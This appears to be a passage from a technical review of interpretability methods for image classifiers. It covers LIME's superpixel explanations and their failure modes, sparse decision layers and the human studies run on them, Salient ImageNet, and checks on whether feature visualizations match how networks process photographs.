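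One pass through a ResNet-50 gives the activations of all 2,048 deep features, but different features usually have different top photographs. Explaining every feature on only its top photograph ($k = 1$) can therefore take about two million passes, and each additional photograph per feature can add about two million more.

Wong and colleagues used $k = 1$ in all their figures to save space. They report that the superpixels were representative of those they found with higher values of $k$, but give no numbers. With only one photograph, readers lose the chance to rule out rival labels. A highlighted patch of orange fur on a fox fits "fur", "orange" and "fox" equally well, but a second photograph with grey fur highlighted would count against "orange". A single photograph also can't reveal that a unit is polysemantic. For the ResNet-50 unit that responds to both crabs and wind instruments, it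 would show only one of the two. Finally, readers can't tell from one photograph whether the highlighted patch reflects the feature or an accident of segmentation and sampling.

Even with a larger $k$, someone still has to look at the highlighted patches and work out what they have in common. Wong and colleagues avoided this problem when they applied LIME to features of language models. Because words recur across sentences, the team averaged each word's coefficient over the entire validation set. Superpixel coefficients can't be averaged this way, because patch 17 of one photograph doesn't correspond to any patch of another.

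### Several features, one highlight

Suppose a photograph has three patches, A, B and C. A feature outputs 4 if A and B are both present, 1 if only one of them is, and 0 if neither is. C has no effect on the output. There are eight possible masks, and in this example all eight have equal weight.

When every mask is included once with equal weight, a patch's coefficient is the average output with the patch on minus the average output with it off. With A on, the output is 4 or 1 depending on B, for an average of 2.5. With A off, it is 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. The coefficient of A is therefore 2. B also gets 2 by symmetry, and C gets 0. The average output over all masks is 1.5. A and B are each on in half the masks, so each contributes 1 to that average, and the intercept is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5.

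A feature that simply adds 2 for A and 2 for B gets the same three coefficients. So do a feature that requires both patches and a feature that requires either one:

| Feature | Neither | One only | Both | Coefficients of A, B, C | Intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger together | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2, 2, 0 | −0.5 | 0.89 |
| Simple sum | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Only together | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2, 2, 0 | −1 | 0.67 |
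| Either one | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

LIME would highlight A and B in all four cases. If A shows a dog's snout and B a tennis ball, the right label could be "dog holding a ball" or "dogs or balls", and the highlight would be the same for either.

Both kinds of feature are plausible in a real network. A deep feature is an average over 49 positions, so two separate patches of plumage can each add to it. A feature that responds to a pattern spanning two patches, such as an eye beside a beak, may need both patches.

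R² is the share of the variation in the output that the linear model accounts for. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how faithful the linear model is and showing this to the user. That would help here, because an R² well below 1 shows that the patches interact. It doesn't show how they interact, since a feature that responds only to both patches together has the same R² as one that responds to either. The intercept differs between these two cases, but the highlighted picture leaves it out.

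LIME's default weights wouldn't solve the problem either. With three patches, they would raise the two coefficients of the "stronger together" feature to about 2.5 and leave those of the simple sum at 2, but LIME would still highlight the same two patches for both features. With 60 patches, the weights are too similar to make much difference.

A direct remedy is to run the network on copies of the photograph with only A removed, only B removed and both removed, leaving the rest intact. Adding a term to the regression for each pair of patches would also work, but 60 patches make 1,770 pairs, more than the default number of samples.

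### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that as the number of samples grows, the coefficients settle around fixed values that depend only on the function, the photograph and the settings. The proof assumes only that the function is bounded, so it covers a feature's activation as well as a class probability. The number of samples they show to be sufficient is proportional to $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$, which is about $10^{40}$ for $d = 60$ patches and the default width $\nu$. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for 1,000 samples.

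The limiting values have a simple form when the kernel is very wide and all the weights approach 1:

$$\beta_j = 2\big(\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid z_j = 1\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,y\,]\big)$$

This is twice the difference between the average output with patch $j$ on and the average output over all masks. It gives the coefficients in the example above. For A, the calculation is 2 × (2.5 − 1.5) = 2. If a feature is the sum of two simpler functions, its limiting coefficients are the sums of theirs.

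Garreau and Mardaoui then work out the coefficients for shape detectors. Such a detector outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the image is greyscale, contains the shape, and has black as its replacement colour. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0, exactly as one would hope. If the shape spans $p$ superpixels, each of them gets about

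$$\frac{1}{2^{\,p-1}}$$

and the rest get about 0. The formula above shows why. The detector fires only when all $p$ patches are on, which happens in a fraction $1/2^p$ of masks. If one of the patches is already on, the fraction is $1/2^{p-1}$. The difference is $1/2^p$, and doubling it gives the result. In an experiment on a handwritten digit with 1,000 samples, the measured coefficients were close to these predictions.

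LIME gives each patch a coefficient of 0.5 when a detector needs two patches, but only 0.0625 when it needs five. The sum of the coefficients also falls, from 1 to about 0.31. This can rank the patches in the wrong order. Suppose a feature's activation rises by 1 when all five patches of a dog's face are present, and by 0.1 when a single patch of grass is present. By additivity, each face patch gets 0.0625 and the grass gets 0.1. A labeller who looked only at the top patch would label the feature "grass", although the face contributes ten times as much to the activation.

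The other solved case is a linear function, which multiplies each pixel $x_u$ by a weight $\lambda_u$ and adds up the results. The coefficient of patch $j$ is then

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in \text{patch } j} \lambda_u (x_u - \bar{x}_u)$$

where $\bar{x}_u$ is the replacement value. The coefficient doesn't depend on the kernel width at all. It is the amount by which the output changes when the replacement covers that patch, which is a sensible definition of the patch's contribution.

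Real networks aren't linear, but for smooth ones, Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME's top patches partly match those of integrated gradients, another attribution method. They found less overlap for more complex networks.

### Where the segmentation cuts

The shape-detector result means segmentation affects the size of the coefficients as well as the outline of the highlight. Suppose a feature detects whole beaks. If the segmentation algorithm cuts a beak into two patches, LIME gives each patch half the coefficient it would give a single patch containing the whole beak. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that this happens even if the second patch contains only a very small part of the shape.

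Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, measured how much the choice of segmentation algorithm matters. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells, with 96.4 per cent test accuracy. They then marked the relevant area by hand in 85 correctly classified images of infected cells. For each algorithm, they computed the Jaccard coefficient between this area and LIME's most important superpixel. The coefficient is the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together, so 1 means a perfect match.

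| Segmentation | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact Watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

With the same network and photographs, the overlap ranged from about a half to nearly perfect depending on the segmentation algorithm. LIME's default did worst. Felzenszwalb's algorithm merges similar neighbouring pixels and produces patches of very uneven size. SLIC and Compact Watershed both favour compact patches, which suits a parasite that appears as a small spot. Schallner and colleagues expect Compact Watershed to do worse on large, uneven features, and suggest that Felzenszwalb's algorithm might do best on those.

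These numbers don't show which segmentation best reveals what the network uses, because Schallner and colleagues tuned every algorithm except default quickshift to maximise this same overlap with the hand-marked area. If the network had relied on something outside that area, a correct explanation would have scored badly. The same tuning would be risky when labelling an unknown feature, because the labeller would be adjusting the patches to match a label already in mind.

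### What replaces a missing patch

The linear formula shows how much the replacement colour matters. Suppose a unit measures the average brightness of one patch, and that patch is clear sky with a uniform brightness of 0.8. Replacing the patch with black gives it a coefficient of 0.8. Replacing it with its own mean colour leaves the image unchanged, so the coefficient is 0 even though the patch fully determines the activation.

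With mean replacement, LIME can therefore miss units that respond to plain colours. Replacing patches with black can miss units that respond to dark patches, since those patches change little. More generally, a coefficient near zero may mean that the unit ignores the patch or that the replacement resembles the patch. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro". The presence or absence of superpixels can't explain that label, however the image is divided, because the tone covers the whole photograph.

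Published descriptions of LIME disagree on its default fill for a patch. Garreau and Mardaoui say it is the patch's mean colour, while *SLICE* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) says LIME sets every pixel in the patch to zero. *SLICE* compared the zero fill with Gaussian blur of various strengths on a photograph of a pet. Over 50 runs of 500 samples each, the network's output varied most between copies with the zero fill and least with the weakest blur. LIME's regression needs some variation in the output, but images with zeroed patches may differ so much from the original that the regression no longer describes how the network behaves near it.

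### Sample count and random seed

Two runs on the same photograph with the same settings draw different masks, and so give different coefficients. With roughly equal weights and many more samples than patches, the standard error of a coefficient is about

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the output that the linear model fails to explain. For $\sigma = 1$, this is 0.16 with 150 samples, 0.06 with 1,000 and 0.03 with 5,000. A patch whose true coefficient is 0.05 would then come out negative in more than a third of runs with 150 samples, about a fifth of runs with 1,000, and 4 per cent of runs with 5,000.

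Bora and colleagues observed such sign changes. In repeated runs on a photograph of a cat, LIME marked some patches as evidence for the predicted class in one run and against it in another, and the order of the patches also changed. Fixing the random seed makes the picture repeatable but does not remove the error, so a labeller learns more from several seeds than from one.

Features that need many patches at once are especially hard to sample. If a unit responds only when eight particular patches are all present, only one mask in 256 leaves them all on. A run of 1,000 samples contains about four such masks, and the whole fit depends on them. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, identify this kind of undersampling as a source of misleading highlights, because it can leave too little variation in the output to fit a linear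 model. They propose stratified sampling, which divides the possible samples into groups and draws from each, and they derive correction factors that keep the estimate unbiased.

### Repairs since 2024

SLICE, the method of Bora and colleagues, tackles instability in two ways. It refits the regression on 10,000 random resamples of the masked copies and looks at how often each patch's coefficient is positive. If the share of positive coefficients is $p$, the *sign entropy* is

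$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Sign entropy is 0 when the sign never changes, 0.81 when a quarter of the signs disagree with the rest, and 1 when positive and negative are equally common. SLICE removes patches with sign entropy above 0, stops perturbing them, and repeats until only stable patches remain. It also replaces the zero fill with Gaussian blur, using the blur strength at which a linear model fits best for each photograph and network.

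Bora and colleagues tested SLICE on 50 photographs from each of two datasets, using Inception v3 and ResNet-50, with 20 runs per photograph. They scored consistency by combining sign entropy with a measure of how similarly two runs rank the patches. SLICE was significantly more consistent than LIME and BayLIME, a Bayesian variant of LIME, for every pairing of dataset and network. Blur alone gave most of the improvement, and removing unstable patches while keeping the zero fill helped less. A later paper, *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'*, repeated the tests with a third dataset and confirmed that SLICE is more consistent than LIME.

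Consistency is necessary for a trustworthy label but doesn't make the label correct. Blurring a patch over a few pixels removes its fine detail but leaves its colour and coarse shape almost intact. Under the linear formula, blurring would greatly change the activation of a unit that responds to fur texture but barely change that of a unit that responds to a broad patch of orange. SLICE could therefore consistently leave the orange patch out of the second unit's highlight.

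Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, instead change the segmentation. Their variant, DSEG-LIME, divides the image with Segment Anything, a model trained to outline objects, so a patch is more likely to be a whole dog or guitar than a fragment of one. DSEG-LIME can then divide the most important patches into parts and run the regression again, for instance to separate a car's doors from its windscreen.

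They compared DSEG with four conventional segmentation methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and an EfficientNet classifier, adjusting the settings so that all five produced similar numbers of patches (about 21 on average). When they removed the patches highlighted by plain LIME, the predicted class changed for 72 photographs with DSEG and for 33 to 44 with the other methods. DSEG's highlights were slightly larger, which probably explains part of the difference. In a test that removed patches one at a time in order of importance, DSEG did worse than SLIC and Watershed with plain LIME, but better than both with other LIME variants.

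Knab and colleagues also asked 87 people to rate explanations of 20 photographs from 1 to 5. DSEG averaged 4.16, the best conventional segmentation 3.25, and quickshift 1.99. People prefer highlights that follow the outlines of objects. But object-shaped patches also encourage people to label units with object names. If a unit responds to a snout but the segmentation treats the whole dog as one segment, LIME can highlight only the whole dog, and "dog" will look like a well-supported label. Dividing the dog into parts would help here, but not for a unit that responds to fur all over the animal. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that explanations people find intuitive may not reflect how a model works.

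SLICE and DSEG-LIME were built and tested to explain class predictions. Their results may not apply to a single feature, which may respond to a texture or fragment that doesn't match any object's outline.

A survey by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), *Which LIME should I trust?*, lists nearly fifty variants of LIME. It sorts the problems they address into five kinds: explanations that aren't local enough, linear models that don't fit the network, results that people can't interpret, instability, and slow computation. Half of the variants have no available code. Many papers compare their variant only with standard LIME, so it is often unclear which of two variants is better.

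Some variants in the survey replace the linear model with one that can represent interactions, as the A-and-B example requires. QLIME fits a quadratic model, and LIMEtree fits regression trees. Either could in principle distinguish a unit that needs a snout and a ball together from one that responds to each separately, but Knab and colleagues list both for tabular data, not images.

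## Both methods used together: the 2021 study of sparse decision layers

A labeller who has both a LIME highlight and a feature visualization can check one against the other. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published panels that allow this check for the deep features of a ResNet-50. Each panel shows a feature's weight for a class, its feature visualization, and the LIME superpixels from the photograph that activates it most. A sparse decision layer kept the panels for each class few enough to read.

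### Making the decision layer sparse

Wong and colleagues fitted the sparse layer with a regression called the *elastic net*. For a single output it solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(b + w\cdot a_i - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\Big(\alpha \lVert w\rVert_1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ holds the normalised deep features of training image $i$, and $y_i$ is the target. The first term penalises errors. The rest penalises the absolute values and squares of the weights. $\lambda$ sets the total penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the split between the two. For 1,000 classes, a classification loss replaces the squared error.

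The absolute-size penalty produces the zeros. After each step, the solver subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every weight, and any weight smaller than that amount becomes zero. If the amount is 0.05, weights of 0.50, 0.08 and −0.03 become 0.45, 0.03 and 0. The squared penalty then shrinks the remaining weights by the same proportion. It also makes highly correlated features enter the model together, whereas the absolute-size penalty alone might keep one and drop the other.

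They repeated the fit for 100 values of $\lambda$, from one so large that every weight was zero to one that left the layer nearly dense. Their solver, glm-saga, took about six hours to fit all 100 layers for ImageNet. They then chose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5 per cent of the best.

The table gives each layer's accuracy in per cent, first with all its features, then with only the 10 largest weights per class, then with everything except those 10.

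| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | All features | Top 10 only | Without the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, dense layer | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 |
| Standard, sparse layer | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| Robust, dense layer | 61.23 | 28.99 | 34.65 |
| Robust, sparse layer | 59.99 | 45.82 | 19.83 |

The sparse layer lowered the standard network's ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 points. The drop was larger on Places-10, a dataset of ten kinds of scene, where accuracy fell from 83.3 to 77.4 per cent. With the sparse layer, ten features per class account for nearly all of the standard network's ImageNet accuracy. With the dense layer, labelling the top ten features for each class would give a poor description of how the network classifies, because it does almost as well without them. The robust network's sparse layer falls between these two cases, since keeping only ten features per class lowers its accuracy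 by 14 points.

The dense and sparse layers use the same deep features, so sparsity reduces the number of labels a reader needs without making any label more accurate. The refitted network is also a different classifier from the original, so a feature that matters in one may matter less in the other.

### Guessing which image scores highest

Wong and colleagues then ran three studies on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, with five annotators per task.

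| Study | Network | What annotators saw | Class names | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Robust | Five feature visualizations with weights, three photographs | Withheld | Sparse and dense layers |
| Naming | Standard | Six whole photographs | Shown | Sparse and dense layers |
| Matching | Robust | Two feature visualizations, one misclassified photograph | Withheld | Responsible and random features |

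The guessing study covered 100 classes, with ten tasks per class for each layer. In each task, annotators saw pictures of five features, drawn at random from those whose weight exceeded 5 per cent of the largest weight for the class. They chose which of three photographs best matched the pictures. When test images were ranked by the probability the model gave the class, one photograph was in the top 0.01 per cent, one between the 98th and 99th percentiles, and one between the 90th and 95th. The correct choice was the photograph with the highest probability.

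Wong and colleagues didn't tell annotators the name of the class, so that it couldn't influence their answers. Someone who knows that the class is "quill" can choose the photograph of a quill without looking at the features, or can see feathers in an ambiguous picture because they expect them.

Annotators chose correctly in 63.0 per cent of tasks with the sparse layer and 35.6 per cent with the dense one. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent. With the sparse layer, they scored 72.2 per cent when the correct photograph belonged to the class and 57.3 per cent when it belonged to another class. (The averages imply that about six in ten tasks were of the second kind.) So annotators didn't succeed only by recognising the object and picking a photograph of it.

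However, most of the gap between the two layers could arise even if people read every picture equally well. The sparse layer in this study used about 39 features per class. Suppose that a class uses $n$ features, that their contributions to the score vary independently and by equal amounts, and that an annotator reads all five pictures perfectly. The correlation between the sum of the five contributions and the full score is then

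$$\sqrt{5/n}$$

which is 0.35 for 40 features and 0.05 for 2,000. Real contributions are unequal, but the point holds: five pictures reveal much more about a sparse layer than about a dense one.

The comparison with chance is better evidence about the pictures. If the pictures had given annotators no useful information, the sparse score would have been near 33 per cent. But the three photographs were so far apart in the ranking that annotators needed only a rough interpretation of the pictures, and they did not have to put it into words.

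### Naming a shared pattern

In the second study, Wong and colleagues did ask annotators to describe features in words. For each layer, they drew 1,000 pairs of classes that both gave substantial weight to the same deep feature. Annotators saw the three photographs from each class that activated the feature most, with the class names above them. One task paired marimbas with ice lollies. Annotators said whether all six photographs shared a prominent pattern, described it, and marked for each class whether it was part of the object or its surroundings. Wong and colleagues call a pattern in the surroundings a *spurious correlation*.

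Annotators found a shared pattern in 20 per cent more cases with the sparse layer, and they judged a smaller fraction of those patterns to be spurious. This suggests that the elastic net tends to keep features that are easier to name. But when annotators found no shared pattern, the feature could be responding to something people can't see, or it could be polysemantic and respond to a different thing in each class, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

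A "yes" also means only that most annotators saw some common pattern, which may not be what activates the feature. Annotators most often described colour and shape. The instructions gave "red color" as an example of a pattern, which may have encouraged such answers.

### Changing the picture to test a label

Wong and colleagues tested some of the labels further. Annotators had described one feature that contributes to "snorkel" as "water", and marked it as part of the surroundings. If the label is right, adding water to a photograph of something else should make the network more likely to predict "snorkel". Wong and colleagues took photographs from other ImageNet classes, hand-marked the region to change, and blended in pictures of water from a web search. The network with the sparse layer then classified the edited photographs as "snorkel". Adding a chain-link fence likewise changed the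 prediction to "ballplayer".

The study reports that such edits consistently changed the sparse network's answer, and in some cases the dense network's too, but it doesn't give a success rate for images. In a language model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, swapping one word for another that pushed the same feature the opposite way flipped the answer 73.1 per cent of the time with a sparse layer and 52.2 per cent with a dense one.

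These edits come closer to testing the causal claim than zeroing a unit does, because they change the content that the label names. The published examples show that adding water leads to "snorkel", but water could raise the snorkel score through other features. Testing this feature's label would also require recording its activation before and after the edit, then zeroing the feature in the edited picture to see whether the "snorkel" prediction disappears. Adding a plain blue area of the same size instead would help to separate the effect of water from that of the color blue.

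### Matching features to errors

The third study concerned misclassified photographs. When the network answers $p$ and the true class is $t$, feature $j$ favours the wrong answer by

$$\gamma_j = (w_{p,j} - w_{t,j})\,a_j$$

If a feature has an activation of 3 and weights of 0.4 for the wrong class and −0.1 for the true one, it adds 3 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 1.5 to the wrong class's lead over the true class. If that lead was smaller than 1.5, setting the feature to zero puts the true class ahead.

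For the robust network in this study, zeroing the feature with the highest $\gamma_j$ corrected 26 per cent of errors, or 5,673 photographs. (The main text gives a figure of over 30 per cent without specifying the network.) Wong and colleagues sampled 1,330 of these 5,673 photographs and showed annotators each one beside two feature visualizations, without class names. One visualization was of the feature that most favoured the true class, and the other was of either the feature responsible for the error or a feature drawn at random from all 2,048.

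Annotators said that the responsible feature matched the photograph 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 16.6 per cent for the random feature. They chose the responsible feature as the better match 60.1 per cent of the time, so they often agreed with the network's mistake. In one case, the network mislabelled a photograph as "maraca", and the responsible feature looked like red tips. The error makes sense if the photograph contains something similar, and Wong and colleagues suggest adding training photographs of maracas without red tips.

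Of the three studies, this one comes closest to comparing a correct interpretation with an incorrect one. If a feature's picture were unrelated to what activates it, annotators should have picked the responsible feature no more often than the random one. But the random feature was a weak comparison, since it probably had little to do with the photograph. The instructions also told annotators to pick at least one picture, and to pick both only if they strongly believed both matched. Annotators always saw the picture for the true class, so they could easily pass over an irrelevant one. A harder test would use a feature that also supports the wrong class but that the photograph barely activates.

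Sparse layers also help explain why a network confuses particular classes. The more features two classes shared, the more often the network mistook one for the other. The robust network confused piers and suspension bridges in 16 per cent of cases in one direction and 24 per cent in the other, and the panels show which features the two classes share.

### No study tested the LIME panels

According to the appendices, annotators did not see LIME superpixels in any of the studies, so the studies did not measure how useful the superpixels or the combined panel are to readers. The naming study was the obvious place to test the superpixels, since its difficulty was that whole photographs share several patterns. Showing superpixel highlights to half of the annotators would have revealed whether the highlights changed the descriptions.

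The human studies also provide no evidence that feature visualizations or LIME superpixels help people interpret the standard ResNet-50, which is 12 points more accurate than the robust network when both have a sparse layer. Wong and colleagues say that feature visualizations of standard networks are often hard to parse, so they put the robust network's pictures in the main text and used that network in both studies that showed feature visualizations. The naming study used the standard network, but without feature visualizations.

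### Salient ImageNet

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) object that even photographs from different classes can share more than one pattern, and that Wong and colleagues didn't highlight any region. In their study, workers saw a feature's top five photographs for a class, a heatmap over each, and a *feature attack*, which alters the photograph to raise the feature's activation. The heatmap comes from the feature's activation map, so it doesn't need superpixels or masked copies.

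They give two examples of how the aids complement each other. In one, the heatmap showed that a feature responded to the ground and not to the water or sky. In the other, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the feature attack amplified the wires.

The features came from a robust ResNet-50 with its ordinary dense layer. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, Singla and Feizi ranked features by average activation times weight and took the top five. Five workers judged whether each feature's pattern belonged to the main object, to separate objects or to the background. By majority vote, 1,000 of the 1,160 features were *core*, or part of the object, and 160 were spurious. At least one feature was spurious in 93 classes, and all five were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

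Spurious features were more common at the fourth and fifth ranks than at the first three, so Singla and Feizi suggest looking beyond the top five features. Wong and colleagues' results for a similar robust network support this, since keeping only the ten largest weights per class gave less than half of the dense layer's accuracy.

A worker can also correctly judge a feature "core" or "spurious" while getting its label wrong. For example, a worker who sees "waves" where the feature responds to "blue" will still correctly place the pattern in the background. Every worker saw photographs, heatmaps and feature attacks together, so the study can't show how much each one helped.

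Singla and Feizi checked whether the judgements extend beyond the five photographs workers saw. For each spurious feature, they took the 65 training photographs of the class that activated it most, about 5 per cent of the class. A second group of workers compared the heatmaps for the five highest and five lowest activations among these. For 152 of the 160 features, most workers said that both sets of heatmaps focused on the same thing. This supports the original judgements over a wider range of activations, though only within one class, and Singla and Feizi didn't run the check for the 1,000 core features.

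They then used the heatmaps as masks to test other networks, adding random noise to the marked region and measuring how much accuracy fell. They preferred noise to a black fill because networks haven't trained on images with black regions, a concern that also applies to LIME's masked copies. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4 per cent of drakes (male ducks) correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered that figure by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region.

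This is strong evidence that the standard network uses water to recognise drakes. But the masks came from features of the robust network, so the result gives no evidence about what any unit in the standard network responds to.

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the masks to all 1,000 classes, tested 42 networks, and found that transformers were more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks. Researchers also use the original dataset to evaluate newer methods. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) follow its protocol to compare the pictures from their automatic labelling method with feature visualizations. Any mistakes the workers made in 2021 would carry over into such comparisons.

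*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) replaces the workers with automatic labels. For each of 26 ImageNet classes, it scores how well the ten most relevant units in the last feature layer of a ResNet50v2 match concepts that should matter for the class. For "ox", it adds a test, much like the water edits, that measures how well the network's ox score separates photographs of oxen from pictures of the spurious concepts made by an image generator. The separation is worse when one picture combines several spurious concepts.

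### Fewer features, shared by more classes

Other researchers have made the decision layer even sparser. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) report in *QPM* that when glm-saga represents 200 bird species with about five features each, it uses 809 different features, so each feature is used for only 1.2 species on average. Such a feature tends to become a detector for its species, and its only accurate label is then the species' name, which doesn't explain the classification.

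Their own model, QPM, allows only 50 features in total and gives each species exactly five, all with a weight of 1. An optimiser chooses features that correlate with their classes, differ from one another and respond to small regions. The network then trains further with these assignments fixed, so that each feature adapts to what its classes share. This makes classes easy to compare. For example, the representations of the Rottweiler and the Doberman differ only in a feature that responds to the head. *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies the same design to a visual foundation model, a large network trained for general use.

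Each of the 50 features is now used for 20 species on average, so its label has to fit all of them. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) found that QPM's features were polysemantic in every architecture tested. When QPM was trained on a mixture of bird and car photographs, some features were used for both bird and car classes.

MonoQPM splits these features after training. For the photographs that activate a feature, it records which of the network's ReLUs are on, groups photographs with similar records, and treats each group as a separate concept. In the mixed dataset, this separated birds from cars perfectly without using labels to tell them apart. On ImageNet, it also reduced false activations. When both models had to return a list of classes that contained the right one 88 per cent of the time, MonoQPM's lists were 66 per cent as long as QPM's. These results show that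 the split is real and useful to the network, but someone still has to name the resulting concepts.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, train a sparse autoencoder to split a network's features into new ones, then have GPT-4.1, a model that accepts images, propose a name for each. They give it ten photographs that activate the feature and ten that don't, with five of the non-activating photographs chosen to resemble the activating ones. In the activating photographs, they highlight the region responsible, much as Wong and colleagues' LIME panels do. De Santis and colleagues treat the proposed name as "only a hypothesis".

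De Santis and colleagues build a new unit to fit each name instead of testing whether the name fits the original feature. GPT-4.1 marks the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 photographs, and a new layer learns to predict these marks. Wong and colleagues' glm-saga then fits a sparse decision layer on top. The accuracy of the resulting model can't confirm the names, because in earlier work that De Santis and colleagues cite, models of this type did about as well with random words as concepts. The new unit's agreement with GPT-4.1's marks supports each name as a label for that unit, but the original feature may still respond to something else.

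## Whether synthetic images reflect how a network handles photographs

Someone who labels a feature "feather" after looking at a synthesised image is drawing a conclusion about photographs, which are what the network normally processes. That conclusion is safe only if the image excites the feature for the same reasons that photographs do. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in an ordinary image classifier and proved that the peak of a function reveals little about the rest of it. They also showed that someone who controls a model, even a robust one, can alter its feature visualizations while barely changing its accuracy. Their other results concern unmanipulated networks.

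### Following an image through the layers

Photographs of cats have things in common, such as paws and fur, so they tend to activate some of the same units as they produce a high "cat" score. A good visualization of "cat" should activate those units too. If a visualization gets a high score by activating quite different units, it doesn't show how the network recognises cats in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues ran this check on an unmodified Inception-V1, the classifier that Olah and colleagues had visualised under the name GoogLeNet. At each layer, they measured how similar the activations from two images were, using Spearman's rank correlation. It compares only the order of the values, from least to most active, so doubling every activation would leave the result unchanged. They averaged the correlation over three kinds of pair:

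- two photographs of the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$)
- two photographs of different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$)
- a visualization of a class and a photograph of that class ($r_{\text{vis}}$)

They then placed the third average on a scale set by the other two:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. If the average similarity at some layer were 0.30 between photographs of the same class, 0.20 between photographs of different classes, and 0.22 between the visualization and photographs of its class, the score would be 0.2.

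Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sub-layers. Geirhos and colleagues estimated that the comparisons between different classes alone would take about 1,800 years, so they drew ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of each, excluded photographs that the network misclassified, and computed only a fraction of the remaining pairs.

Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations were about as similar to photographs of their own class as photographs of other classes were, and the similarity rose only in later layers. Some late rise is expected regardless of what happens earlier, because the optimisation directly increases a score that the network computes from its last layers.

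Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would do as badly as the visualizations by recomputing the two baselines with less familiar photographs. They used ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of the same classes on which standard classifiers lose roughly 10 to 15 per cent of their accuracy, and NINCO, which contains photographs of things outside all the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs from the same NINCO class still resembled one another much more than the visualizations resembled photographs of their own class. So a moderate change in the kind of image doesn't explain the result, although the visualizations may simply be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

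### What the check leaves open

The check uses the last layer because each unit there is trained to respond to one class, so photographs of that class are the right comparison. For a channel in the middle of the network, nobody knows in advance which photographs belong together, and choosing them by content would require the label that the visualization was supposed to suggest. The result therefore applies to class scores but not to deep features or earlier channels, which are what people usually want to label.

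The measure is also sensitive to layout. The correlation compares activation maps position by position, using 802,816 values in the largest layer. A picture tiled with dog snouts will therefore differ from a photograph of one dog partly because the snouts are in different places, even if the same channels respond to both. Averaging each channel over all positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the mismatch comes from layout.

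A visualization can pass the check and still mislead a labeller. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. Suppose a unit responds only to grass, but its visualization shows realistic cows on grass. The visualization would pass because it activates the same units as the photographs, but a labeller would wrongly label the unit "cow".

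A label can still be right when its visualization fails the check. A visualization of "cat" may activate unusual units in the early layers and still show a recognisable cat. Failure matters more to someone tracing a class back to its parts, as with the hypothetical husky unit that draws on units for snouts, fur and snow. If the husky visualization activates different units than photographs of huskies do, it will suggest the wrong parts.

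Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This is a broad conclusion from ten classes, one network and one way of making the pictures, and they acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

### Methods that stay closer to photographs

*Feature Accentuation* reports the same kind of check, using ordinary (Pearson) correlation instead of rank correlation. Conventional visualizations again took a different path from photographs. Accentuated photographs followed the path of their target class, and on average they resembled photographs of that class more closely than those photographs resembled one another. Photographs of one class differ in background and viewpoint, and the method probably exaggerates what they share, which would explain the closer resemblance.

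However, the method was likely to pass, because its penalty keeps the activations in one layer close to those of the starting photograph. With no penalty, the images drifted away from the path that photographs take and came to resemble ordinary feature visualizations. With a very strong penalty, they stayed close to the starting photograph, and an unaltered photograph passes automatically. The result does show that the ascent can strengthen a feature without leaving the path that photographs take. But a labeller still has to judge whether the visible changes show what originally excited the feature.

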